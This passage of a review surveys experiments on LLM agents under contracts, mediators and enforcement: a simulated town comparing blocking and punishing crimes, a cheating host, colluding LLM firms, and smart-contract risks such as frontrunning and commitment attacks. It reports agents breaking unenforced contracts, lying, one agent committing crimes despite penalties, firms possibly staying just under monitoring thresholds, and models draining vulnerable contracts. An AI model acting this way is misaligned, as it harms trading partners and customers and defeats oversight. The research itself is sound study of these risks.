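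The rules also affected how the gains were split. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3% when buyers did. The side that posted prices got the smaller share, probably because it made its offers generous enough to be sure of a sale. The choice between these two systems therefore matters to buyers and sellers, even if it might not matter to an owner who cares only about the total.

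No model did best under every set of rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% of the possible gain with sealed prices and 81% in random pairs, but only 35.2% when agents arrived in turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4% when agents arrived in turn and 33.2% in random pairs. A model's performance under one set of rules therefore doesn't reliably predict its performance under another. Chupilkin used only one pattern of values and costs, so the exact ranking might change in other markets.

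*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied two groups of five agents that had to find partners. Outcomes were closer to what the designer intended when the rules were strategy-proof, meaning that an agent couldn't gain by misstating its preferences. Such rules spare agents from having to guess what others will do.

### From experiments to deployed agents

Most of this evidence comes from games with a few actions and fully stated payoffs. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests contracts in a game that takes more planning. Two agents cross a board and pay for each square with a chip of its colour, but each lacks the colour that the other has. They can promise to pay for each other's moves. Without a contract, they broke 32% of these promises. Code-enforced contracts raised the pair's total from 77% to 89% of the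 maximum.

On boards where only one agent needed help, contracts raised that agent's reward by 68% and did not significantly change the other's. An agent that doesn't need help may therefore see little reason to sign, even if the contract increases the agents' total reward.

Another limit is that both Tewolde and colleagues and Ng and Shen told their agents to be selfish. Binding rules may add less when agents already tend to keep their word. Huang and colleagues' models, when given no particular goal, did about as well with unenforced agreements as with enforced ones. But owners will often want an agent to put their interests first. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) told three recent models to maximise their own payoff under supply contracts that nobody enforced. The agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of games,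 depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived.

Telling the agents not to cheat first, or telling them they would deal with the same partner again, cut these rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Owners can make their own agents more trustworthy this way, but a partner can't see an agent's instructions. A partner can't rely on an agent's past honesty either. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same model could keep all its public announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

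In the experiments with enforced rules, the terms were precise and the software applied them correctly and impartially. Wyse and colleagues tried a less exact arrangement, in which another language model read the agents' negotiation and decided which moves their agreement covered. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with this arrangement, compared with 79% under coded contracts and 61% with no contract. The judging model was usually right, but agents relied too much on their agreement and made only half as many extra deals as those with coded contracts.

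Weaker models may also find contracts too complicated. Tewolde and colleagues tested this with the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can each play safe by hunting alone. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. With contracts, both models averaged about 3.5 out of 5 points, roughly what they got with no mechanism.

Newer models have less trouble with the rules. In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol correctly answered every question about the payoffs in a contract game. Writing a good contract is harder than understanding one. When prices and deliveries were very unpredictable, only three of the nine pairings that Sajja and Zimmermann tested in one setting agreed on contracts that benefited both sides. Unless prompted, the agents didn't include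 clauses for what to do if something went wrong.

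## Is it better to block forbidden actions or to punish them?

Agents can still defect under a contract that fines defectors, but not when a mediator exchanges the goods for them. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents earned the most with such a mediator and the least when they had to pay to punish each other. This suggests that blocking is better, but researchers in multi-agent systems had considered the choice long before language models, and several leading figures in the field wanted agents to be able to break rules.

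### Why some designers wanted breakable rules

Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the philosopher Andrew Jones and the computer scientist Marek Sergot with bringing the distinction into this field, in a 1993 work on law and computer systems. In a related chapter, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems* (1995), Jones and Sergot use the library regulations at Imperial College as their example. They argue that a system needs some logic of obligation as soon as it has to separate what ought to be the case from what is the case. A library has to do this because a book that ought to be back by Friday may not have been returned.

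Software can make a rule unbreakable only if it controls the thing the rule is about. In an example from Noriega and colleagues, a bank's computer can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. They add that a rule nobody can break is more like a law of physics than a norm.

The most thorough attempt to build unbreakable rules was the electronic institution, a platform that lets agents interact only through approved messages. *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) formally defined the idea. Electronic institutions were meant for open systems, where nobody knows the participants in advance and different people have built them to pursue different interests (Arcos, Esteva and colleagues, 2005).

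*Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007) explains how such a platform works. The platform divides an activity into scenes, such as an auction and the payment that follows. Each scene has roles, such as buyer and auctioneer, and a fixed set of messages that each role may send at each stage. Every agent communicates through software called a governor, which forwards a message only if it fits the current stage. If a buyer bids after the auction has closed, the governor doesn't pass the bid on.

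Aldewereld and colleagues thought this restricted agents too severely, so they had the platform record violations and gave an enforcing agent the duty to respond to them. In their example, an agent that smokes during a scene loses 50 credits.

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use chess to show that the same rules give players different options depending on the method of enforcement. In a computer version that accepts only legal moves, nobody can move a rook like a bishop. With an automatic referee that penalises every illegal move, a player could make one on purpose to distract the opponent, and accept the penalty. With a human referee who sometimes misses illegal moves, a player who never cheats can earn a reputation for honesty.

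They give two main reasons for leaving a rule breakable. Blocking can make ordinary business cumbersome. To rule out damaged parcels altogether, a courier would have to wait at every door while the recipient checked the contents. Violations can also be useful, because an agent may have a goal that is worth the penalty. Blocking also requires the designer to know every acceptable move beforehand. Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh make a similar point in *KONT* about medical emergencies, where a restriction that normally prevents harm can stop somebody from helping.

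Whether blocking or punishing is better depends heavily on how well penalties deter. Suppose agents would misuse an action 100 times, doing harm worth 1 each time, and use it in five real emergencies, doing good worth 10 each time. Blocking the action avoids harm of 100 but gives up benefits of 50. A penalty that deters 60% of the misuse and none of the emergency use leaves harm of 40 and keeps the benefit of 50, so it is slightly better than blocking. If the penalty deters less than half of the misuse, blocking is better.

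Grossi and colleagues doubted that punishment could be relied on to deter software agents. Designers of human punishments can assume that people dislike prison and fines. An institution can't assume the same of agents, because different developers build them and it can't see inside them. A ban doesn't deter an agent that has no need to come back, and a fine restricts an agent only if its budget is limited. Probation, which works on people as a warning, would have no effect on most agents. An agent that understands the rules might add the penalty to its costs and break the rule anyway.

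### A town where software could refuse a crime

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared blocking and punishment directly in a rebuilt version of Akkil and colleagues' simulated town. The original software isn't public, so they worked from its published prompts, agent profiles, constitution and logs. They adjusted their version until it behaved much like the violent town of Grok agents.

The simulated town has 25 places and ten agents. The agents all run the same Grok model, chosen as the hardest case. Each agent takes a turn once every simulated hour and can use any of 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Four of the tools are for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Agents lose energy over time and pay a credit to recharge, and an agent that goes ten hours without energy dies.

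The first study tested seven versions of the town in three runs each, and each run lasted three simulated days. In one version, nothing enforced the rules. In another, every action became a digitally signed entry in a permanent record, but no software or agent acted on that record. Runs averaged 12.3 crimes without the record and 8.7 with it. Since runs without the record ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, this difference is no evidence that signing helped.

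In the strictest version, software checked each signed entry and refused any crime before it took effect. There were no crimes in any of the three runs, nor in five more runs in the second study. This would be true of any model, because the design made crimes impossible to carry out.

The software refused 124 attempts at forbidden actions over the eight runs, and a single agent called Anchor made 109 of them. Anchor's profile, which came from the original town, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions physical confrontations. Blocking protected the other agents but did not change Anchor's behaviour. It also did not solve the towns' other problems. One of the first three strict towns collapsed because agents ran out of energy, and the researchers had to change the rules on recharging before the second study.

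The remaining four versions allowed each type of crime up to a limit. The lowest limit matched how often Australians fall victim to that crime, and the others were 10, 30 and 100 times as high. No run exceeded its limits. A quota could allow rare justified exceptions without anyone having to judge them. But the whole town shared it, so an aggressive agent could use it up before an agent with a better reason needed it. In one run, agents used up the quota for intimidation, the mildest of the four crimes, and moved on to punching. Blocking only the most common offence may therefore push agents towards a worse one.

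### Punishment after the fact

The second study, with 26 runs, added punishment. To give agents a reason to offend, Hyland-Wood and colleagues made each punch or act of intimidation earn 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay for work. Victims and witnesses could report a crime at the police station, and if the software accepted the report, it immediately penalised the offender.

It decided this in one of two ways. With uncertain proof, it accepted a report of a real crime with a probability taken from New South Wales police figures, such as 48.6% for intimidation and 21.1% for theft. With proof from the record, it checked for the signed entry, so it accepted every report of a real crime.

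Hardly any agents walked to the police station, so the third study let them report from anywhere. That study ran ten times, for two days each. The table gives totals over five runs of each version. It leaves out six runs of the second study in which Influence had no effect.

| Study and version | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports per 100 crimes | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
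| Second: no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Second: punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 16 | 17 of 43 |
| Second: punishment, proof from the record | 251 | 9 | 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Second: blocking | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Third: punishment, uncertain proof | 126 | 28 | 32 | 21 of 50 |
| Third: punishment, proof from the record | 107 | 11 | 33 | 36 of 39 |

In the second study, towns with punishment had more crime than towns with no enforcement. This doesn't mean that punishment caused crime, because the runs varied widely. Among the runs with proof from the record, one had 2 crimes and another had 123. One agent, Anchor, committed so many crimes that the total rose under punishment, even though the other nine committed fewer, which is consistent with deterrence.

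In the third study, 42% of reports were proven when proof was uncertain, compared with 92% when the record made proof certain, and the three unproven reports in towns with the record matched no crime. The gap between these percentages mostly reflects the probabilities that the researchers chose, so the difference in crime is more useful. Towns with the record had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs, and 118 in total, compared with 154 in towns without it.

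Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction to the other nine agents, whose crimes fell from 28 to 11. But Anchor's crimes also fell, from 126 to 107, which accounts for slightly more than half of the total reduction. With only five runs of each version, chance could explain either change. Some agents were also told that a reported crime "is always proven" and others that it might be, so this instruction may have reduced crime more than the proof itself did.

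Punishments had no visible effect on the agents punished. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour, which is a single turn. Another crime followed 49 of the 57 punishments, and seven of the other eight came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend. Anchor received 54 of the 57 punishments. In its reasoning, it treated being reported as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

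Reporting was also risky. In the second study, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had reported them, and in the third study they committed 32. Blocking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on agents reporting crimes.

### Why crime still paid

The penalties were too low even for an agent that cared about them. In the rough calculation that Hyland-Wood and colleagues give for intimidation, the offender gains 80 from the crime and loses 210 if a report is proven. Agents reported about one crime in three. With certain proof, the expected cost was therefore

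0.33 × 210 ≈ 69,

which left an average profit of 11 per crime. With uncertain proof, the expected cost was 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34, and the profit was 46.

A small change would have reversed this. When proof is certain, crime no longer yields a net gain once agents report more than 80/210, or 38%, of crimes. At the existing reporting rate, a penalty of about 245 would also have been enough. When proof is uncertain, agents would have had to report 78% of crimes. Better evidence thus greatly lowers the reporting rate needed to deter crime, but it can't make up for victims who don't report.

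The agents would probably have ignored a slightly larger penalty, because they paid so little attention to the reward for crime. In the six runs where Influence had no effect, crime brought the offender little of use, so it should have dropped if agents were weighing gains against losses. It was lower than in the ordinary version in three of the six comparisons and higher in the other three.

The experiment tested deterrence under hard but narrow conditions. It used a single model, and about nine-tenths of the crime in the second study came from one agent that was instructed to pursue conflict. Punishment might work better when offences are spread across many agents with ordinary goals. The runs were also too short for agents to develop bad reputations.

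The comparison favored blocking in other ways. The four crimes had no obvious legitimate use in the town, so the experiment left out emergencies that justify breaking a rule, which are the best argument for keeping rules breakable. The researchers didn't measure what honest agents lose when software restricts them. Agents couldn't attack the software, though they could still insult or mislead one another with the permitted tools. A single honest program applied all the rules, but the researchers dropped that assumption in a fourth study with a dishonest host.

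Two of the three researchers designed the record-keeping protocol, and all three designed the system that refuses actions, so they had an interest in its success. To limit bias, they set their hypotheses before the main runs of each study and reported every run, including those with unfavorable results.

### Fines that worked

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that penalties did much better in a simulated Cournot market, where firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly decide how much to make of two products. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Each firm can make one product more cheaply than the other, so they can either compete in both products or quietly take one each.

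The study repeats an earlier experiment in which two firms can each make two products. Each product's price is 100 minus half the total quantity sold. A unit costs a firm 40 for one product and 50 for the other, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, the price of both is about 63, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it earns the most by selling 60 units at 70, for a profit of 1,800. Splitting the market therefore earns each firm an extra 356 a round, at their customers' expense.

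Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition for deterrence as

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Their lowest fine takes 35% of a round's profit, which would be 630 in this example. It would deter collusion if it followed at least 56% of collusive rounds. A fine of 75% would have to follow only 26% of them, and a fine of 100% only 20%.

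The experiment compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, both firms' instructions included a written ban. In the third, a program compared the published quantities with fixed thresholds in every round and imposed penalties according to a public graph of rules. A firm that showed signs of collusion first received a warning, then fines that grew with repeated violations, and finally a suspension lasting several rounds. It could earn credits towards lower fines by competing again. The program could impose only the penalties listed in the graph, and it recorded each one in a permanent log.

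| Version | Average collusion score (0 to 4) | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Escalating penalties | 1.82 | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average. It helped when both firms ran Grok-4 Fast, lowering the score from 3.20 to 2.40, but firms running GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models.

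Firms in 81 of the 90 runs received at least one penalty, so they did not simply follow the rules from the start. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but suspended a firm only 12 times. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from firms changing their behaviour rather than being removed from the market.

Some of that change may be superficial. The program looked for firms that specialised in one product or dominated it, and the collusion score measured the same things. A firm that learned to stay just below the thresholds would have scored well, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might do this. Lower profits suggest that real competition increased, but fines may account for part of the drop. Firms facing penalties also received a new notice every round about their status and how to improve it, while the written ban never changed. A version with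 the notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

### When agents have to punish each other

The market's program enforced the rules at no cost to the firms. When agents must spend their own resources to punish, each would prefer that another agent did it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would join a group whose members could punish, and whether they would then do so.

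Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that didn't. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. Members of the group that allowed punishments and rewards received 20 more tokens, and could spend each one to either take 3 tokens from another member or give another member 1.

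If all seven join the group with sanctions, a member that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens but loses 20 × 1.6/7, or about 4.6, from its own share of the fund, so it comes out 15.4 ahead. If each of the other six spent one token on punishing it, it would lose 18 tokens and be worse off than if it had contributed. The punishment would take only six tokens from the group in total, but any one of the six can save its token and leave the punishing to the others.

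The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in 2006. The figure for how many people joined the group with sanctions comes from the final rounds.

| Player | Joined the group with sanctions | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
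| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They generally contributed less, and o1-mini often explained that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o1-preview played only once, so the results are a poor guide to how newer models would behave.

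People in the earlier experiment punished more than they rewarded. Every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o almost never punished anyone. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understood deterrence at all. A group that only rewards may do well while everyone cooperates, but it has no tested way to deal with a member that doesn't.

The experiment can't show that sanctions made the successful groups cooperate, because the agents chose which group to join and cooperative models may have been more likely to choose sanctions. GPT-4o-mini joined the group with sanctions only 59% of the time, yet it contributed more than GPT-4o, which nearly always joined. The medium version of o3-mini joined every time but contributed only about half of its tokens.

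### What a penalty needs in order to deter

The clearest difference between the market and the town is what the agents wanted. Fines reduced the profit that the firms were seeking, whereas punishment gave Anchor, whose goal was conflict, something new to fight about. The choice of model probably matters less, because penalties cut the collusion score from 3.20 to 1.53 when both firms in the market ran Grok-4 Fast. The town used a different version of Grok, however, so the model may still have played some part.

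Detection was also much more reliable in the market. The program monitored every quantity in every round, whereas two-thirds of the crimes in the town went unreported even when reporting took no effort. Automatic enforcement also means that agents don't have to pay to punish others. In Ng and Shen's market, honest agents were slightly better off with an automatic regulator than with messages alone, but much worse off when they had to pay to punish.

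Blocking doesn't depend on what an agent wants, but software has to recognise the forbidden action when the agent attempts it. This is easy for a punch that needs a particular tool. It is much harder for collusion, because making 60 units of a product is legal and only the pattern over many rounds shows that the firms are colluding. Hyland-Wood and colleagues therefore recommend blocking actions that must never happen and punishing those that software can't block in advance. Grossi and colleagues likewise expected most institutions to block a few actions and punish the rest.

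A temporary ban combines the two methods. The agent can break the rule once, and the software then blocks further violations for a while. This would stop even an agent like Anchor that doesn't respond to penalties, as long as it can't return under another name.

Penalties may also work through an agent's owner. Noriega and colleagues argue that when agents represent people, the rules apply to those people, who must bear the consequences. Grossi and colleagues note that for simple agents, a sanction mainly gives the developer an incentive to redesign them. An owner who had to pay real money whenever Anchor threatened somebody would have a good reason to rewrite Anchor's profile. The town had no such owners, so Anchor kept the same instructions after every punishment.

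## Who keeps the enforcer honest? Smart contracts and shared records

In the first three studies of the simulated town, every agent could trust the software that applied the rules. A real host might favour its own agents, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues gave the town a cheating host in their fourth study.

### A host with agents of its own

The researchers divided the ten agents at random among three organisations, A, B and C. C got four agents, including Anchor, which had instructions to pursue conflict. A and B got three each. In all versions of the town, software was supposed to block every crime, and agents could report any crime that got through. The researchers ran each of four versions five times, for two simulated days.

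In two versions, C hosted the platform. It ran the software that refused crimes, kept the only log and judged reports against that log. In one version it did this honestly. In the other it cheated in three ways:

- It skipped the check on its own agents, so they could commit crimes.
- It deleted their crimes from the log.
- Every four hours, it filed a false report in which one of its agents accused an innocent agent of A or B of intimidation.

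The other two versions had no host. Each organisation kept its own copy of a shared record of signed actions. The town carried out an action only if both other organisations had accepted the record's entry for it. When C accused one of A's agents of a crime, the report succeeded only if B found the crime in its own copy. C was honest in one of these versions and tried the same three cheats in the other.

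| Version | Crimes by C's agents | Attempts refused | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | – |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | 88 | – |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, and 39 of them were against agents of its own organisation. Agents filed 42 complaints under the cheating host, including 15 from C's own agents, and the host rejected every one.

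An honest host did as well as the shared record, so the record is useful mainly as protection against a dishonest host. A and B have reason to want it because they can't tell from outside whether a host is honest.

These results mostly follow from the design. The shared record did not depend on C's reports about its own agents, so C's cheating could not have worked. Hyland-Wood and colleagues scripted the cheating and treated the figures for crimes and false reports as checks that the software worked as intended.

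The tests were also limited to cheats that the record was built to stop. Since every action needed the approval of both other organisations, C could have blocked everything that A's and B's agents tried to do. If B had joined C, the two could probably have convicted innocent agents from A.

When the host cheated, the agents of A and B filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, while the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to stop filing reports that had no effect, or to retaliate. But A and B's agents attempted about as many crimes against C's agents as they did under an honest host, and nobody proposed expelling any of C's agents.

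One possible reason is that their instructions told them a reported crime "is proven from the record", which was false in this version. They also had only two days to discover the cheating. Still, owners can't assume that their agents will notice a dishonest host and do something about it.

### How a smart contract enforces a deal

The town's shared record relied on three organisations that could identify each other. Public blockchains let strangers keep a shared record too. A blockchain is a log of transactions, arranged in blocks, and many computers each keep a copy. Computers called validators check new blocks. The log also stores smart contracts.

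Suppose one agent will pay another $100 to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633. (A real job of this kind would use a number with hundreds of digits.) They could enforce the deal as follows:

1. The agents agree on terms and one of them publishes the program. If the seller submits a correct answer by noon on Friday, it gets all the money in the contract. Otherwise the buyer gets it.
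2. The buyer sends $100 to the program and the seller sends a deposit of $20, each in a signed transaction. Neither can now withdraw its money.
3. The seller finds the answer, 89 and 97, and sends it to the program in another signed transaction.
4. One validator puts this transaction in a new block and runs the program. The others run the same program on the same numbers, and accept the block only if they get the same result.
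5. The program multiplies 89 by 97, gets 8,633 and pays the seller $120. If noon on Friday passes without a correct answer, the buyer can send a transaction that makes the program pay it the $120 instead.

No single validator can steal the deposits or pay the wrong agent, because the others would reject its block. But enough validators acting together could do so. Cong and He (2018) point out in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* that every such system depends on some form of majority vote. Many blockchains give validators influence in proportion to their computing power or the money they stake, so nobody can gain influence just by opening more accounts.

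The contract can pay out only what it holds. Even if the buyer would lose $5,000 without the answer, the seller can walk away and lose only $20. A larger deposit would protect the buyer better, but the seller would have to tie up more money for every job.

Neither agent can reopen the terms, which can help both of them. Suppose the seller must buy special equipment before starting. In an ordinary deal, the buyer could demand a lower price once the seller had paid for it. A seller that expected this might turn the job down. Economists call this the holdup problem. *Can Blockchain Solve the Holdup Problem in Contracts* argues that blockchains can increase the gains from trade by making a contract impossible to renegotiate.

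### Facts from outside the chain

Validators can check a multiplication, but they can't see whether a parcel has arrived. A contract that pays on delivery therefore needs a source of outside facts, known as an oracle. In the simplest case, the contract names an account in advance and treats whatever that account posts as true. All the validators then agree on the payout, even if the post is false. Whoever controls the oracle decides who gets paid, much as C decided which crimes had happened when it kept the only log.

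Several reporters are harder to corrupt than one. In Cong and He's model, several reporters see whether the goods arrived, and the contract treats the goods as delivered with a probability equal to the share of reporters that report a delivery. Suppose each reporter would gain $60 from a false outcome but lose $5 worth of reputation by lying. With ten reporters, one lie shifts the probability by 10 percentage points, which is worth $6 to the reporter, so it lies. With twenty reporters, one lie shifts the probability by only 5 points, which is worth $3, so the reporter tells the truth.

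The calculation assumes that each reporter decides alone. If all twenty lie together, each gains $60 at a cost of $5. One operator might also control most of the twenty accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that systems of AI agents are more exposed to these attacks than groups of people are, and they doubt that checking identities is a practical remedy.

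Sometimes the missing fact is about an agent itself. An owner might promise that its agent runs a particular model with particular instructions, and other agents may need to verify this. Cryptography can prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that this worked for models the size of GPT-2, but took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model alone. GPT-2 is far smaller than the models agents use now.

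A cheaper method is to accept such promises and penalise breaches, but as with any deterrent, the penalty has to outweigh the gain.

### Profiting from the order of transactions

Even when every validator follows the rules, the one that builds each block decides which waiting transactions go in and in what order. The profit it can make from this power is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

Suppose the $100 for factoring 8,633 is open to anyone. An agent works out the answer and submits it. The validator building the next block copies the answer into its own transaction, which it places ahead of the agent's. The program pays the validator, and the other validators confirm the payment because the program ran correctly. This wouldn't have worked in the earlier deal, because that contract could pay only the buyer or the seller.

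Ordinary trades are vulnerable too. Imagine a program that sells vouchers for machine time. The first costs $10, each sale raises the price by $1, and the program will buy vouchers back at the price of the last one sold, lowering the price by $1 each time. An agent orders ten vouchers, which should cost it $145. The validator sees the order and arranges the block like this:

| Order in the block | Vouchers | Price of each | Total |
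|---|---|---|---|
| Validator buys | 5 | $10 to $14 | $60 |
| Agent buys | 10 | $15 to $24 | $195 |
| Validator sells | 5 | $24 down to $20 | $110 |

The validator makes $50, the same amount the agent overpays. Buying just before someone else's order is called frontrunning, and trading just after it is called backrunning.

Thousands of validators don't prevent this, because they check that the program ran correctly, not that the order of transactions was fair. The agent can partly protect itself by setting a maximum price. A limit of $150 would make this attack fail, because if the attacker bought even one voucher first, the agent's bill would rise to $155.

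Hiding an order's contents until its place in the queue is fixed would be more thorough. Cong and He mention a proposal in which the sender secures that place by publishing a coded fingerprint of the order, then reveals the contents later. But this takes two steps, and a sender could decline to reveal an order it no longer wanted.

Sun and colleagues argue that research on cooperation among AI agents has largely overlooked this problem. Experiments with contracts and mediators usually assume that whoever runs the mechanism has no stake in the outcome. On real blockchains, people and programs already compete for such profits, and the sums involved range from millions to billions of dollars. The researchers work for organisations with an interest in the technology, including the Ethereum Foundation, and they report no experiments. But their point also applies to ordinary hosts. A host that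 can see every bid for a shared machine before it closes the auction can bid just enough to win.

### The advantage of committing first

A smart contract can also enforce a threat. Suppose A and B have to divide $100. B proposes a split, and if A refuses, neither gets anything. A would accept even $1, since it would otherwise get nothing, so B offers $1 and keeps $99. A could threaten to refuse anything below $90, but without a contract to enforce the threat, B would have no reason to believe it.

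Now suppose A first publishes a smart contract that answers on its behalf and rejects any offer below $90. B can read the code and knows that A can't override it. If B offers less than $90, it gets nothing, so it offers $90 and keeps $10.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses contracts of this kind, including ones that respond to other contracts. B could gain the advantage by publishing its contract before A does, offering A $10 if A has not bound itself to anything and $0 otherwise. A then does best to make no commitment and take the $10, while B keeps $90. Committing first is never a disadvantage, because an agent can always publish a contract that binds it to nothing. If each agent binds itself to demand $90 without seeing the other's contract, both get nothing.

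In this example, an agent gets $80 more by committing first than by committing second, so it might pay a validator to put its contract ahead of the other's. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents might even attack the network to block their rivals' commitments.

The proposer in Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem also kept the whole gain from a contract, but that contract took effect only if everyone accepted it. A's contract needs nobody else's consent. A platform could require consent for contracts made on it, but it can't stop agents from making other commitments on a public blockchain.

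Outside commitments can undermine a contract that works well on its own. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, examined two designs for an escrow contract, which holds the buyer's payment until a trade is complete. Under one design, the seller could publish a second contract that forced the buyer to dispute delivery of an item it had received, and the buyer then lost its deposit. The other design, meant to do the same job, was immune. A computer can quickly check whether a design is immune if there are only two agents and each can see the other's moves. With more agents, the problem is NP-hard in general.

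Auctions are also vulnerable. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2023), by the same two researchers, considers several bidders that want one item each. Suppose three agents bid for two slots on a machine, and a slot is worth $6 to the first agent, $10 to the second and $12 to the third. Normally the second and third agents bid just over $6 and win.

The third agent instead publishes a contract. If the other two bind themselves to bid one cent, it will bid two cents. Otherwise it will bid just over $6 as usual. The other two then face a choice between the ordinary auction and an equal chance of getting the remaining slot almost free. Ignoring the cents, the average gains are:

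| | Ordinary auction | After the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a value of $6 | $0 | $3 |
| Agent with a value of $10 | $4 | $5 |
| Agent with a value of $12 | $6 | $12 |
| Owner of the machine | $12 | $0 |
| Total | $22 | $20 |

Both agents do better by going along with the third. The owner of the machine loses its income, and the total falls because the slot sometimes goes to an agent that values it less.

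The attack requires bidders to know roughly how much the others value the items. It also works best when their values are fairly similar, because an agent that values a slot very highly would rather pay $6 than risk missing out. Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack would in theory work on Ethereum's system for charging for space in a block, except for the base fee that everyone has to pay. They don't report that anyone has done it.

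### How shared records can help cartels

Sellers can conspire against their customers, as the buyers in that auction did against the owner of the machine, and smart contracts give them a direct way to do it. Cong and He describe a contract that could seize the profits of any seller that breaks a price agreement and pay them to the other sellers. The threat would hold even very impatient sellers to the agreement. But such a contract is easy to detect, and competition law can forbid it.

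They worry more about sellers that collude without a contract about prices. In an illustration of their model, two sellers keep prices high and share their customers. Customers come on 60% of days. On those days each seller earns $5, but either could earn $10 by undercutting the other.

Each seller can see only its own customers. If none come, it can't tell whether business is slow or its partner has taken them all. To deter cheating, the two agree to end the arrangement and sell at cost from then on if either has a day without customers. Suppose a dollar tomorrow is worth 80 cents today. The future of the arrangement is then worth only about $4.60 to each seller, because a slow day will soon end it. Undercutting brings an extra $5 immediately, so each seller has a reason to cheat.

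Now suppose both sellers help verify deliveries on a shared blockchain. Even if the customers' details are hidden, a seller asked to verify a delivery learns that customers came that day. The sellers no longer have to start a price war after a slow day, since they can recognise real cheating. This raises the future value of the arrangement to $12 for each seller, so both keep their prices high.

The same technology can also help customers. Without it, they may refuse to buy from a newcomer that could be a fraud. With it, an honest newcomer can offer a contract that pays only on delivery. A fraud would gain nothing by offering the same contract. Customers may end up better or worse off, depending on whether the extra competition from newcomers outweighs the easier collusion.

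Cong and He suggest keeping sellers out of the group that maintains the record. That would make collusion harder, but the sellers would have to trust somebody else to keep the record honestly. In the town, A and B were safe from a cheating host because they checked everything themselves. But a record that every party can check also lets rivals see more of each other's business. Encryption can reduce this problem, although a request to verify something still reveals some information.

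### Flaws in the code

Ordering, first commitments and collusion cause trouble even when a contract does exactly what its programmers intended, and often it doesn't. A smart contract that holds money is an attractive target because a flaw may let someone take the money directly. In November 2025, as Anthropic describes, an attacker stole more than $120 million from other users of Balancer, a system for trading cryptocurrencies, by exploiting a rounding error in its code, which the validators had run as written.

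AI systems have become much better at exploiting such flaws. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test based on 117 serious flaws, most of them from public competitions to find errors in contracts. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% at draining money from vulnerable contracts in a simulation, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May, Claude Mythos Preview could exploit all 12 of the recently attacked contracts it was given, with up to eight attempts at each.

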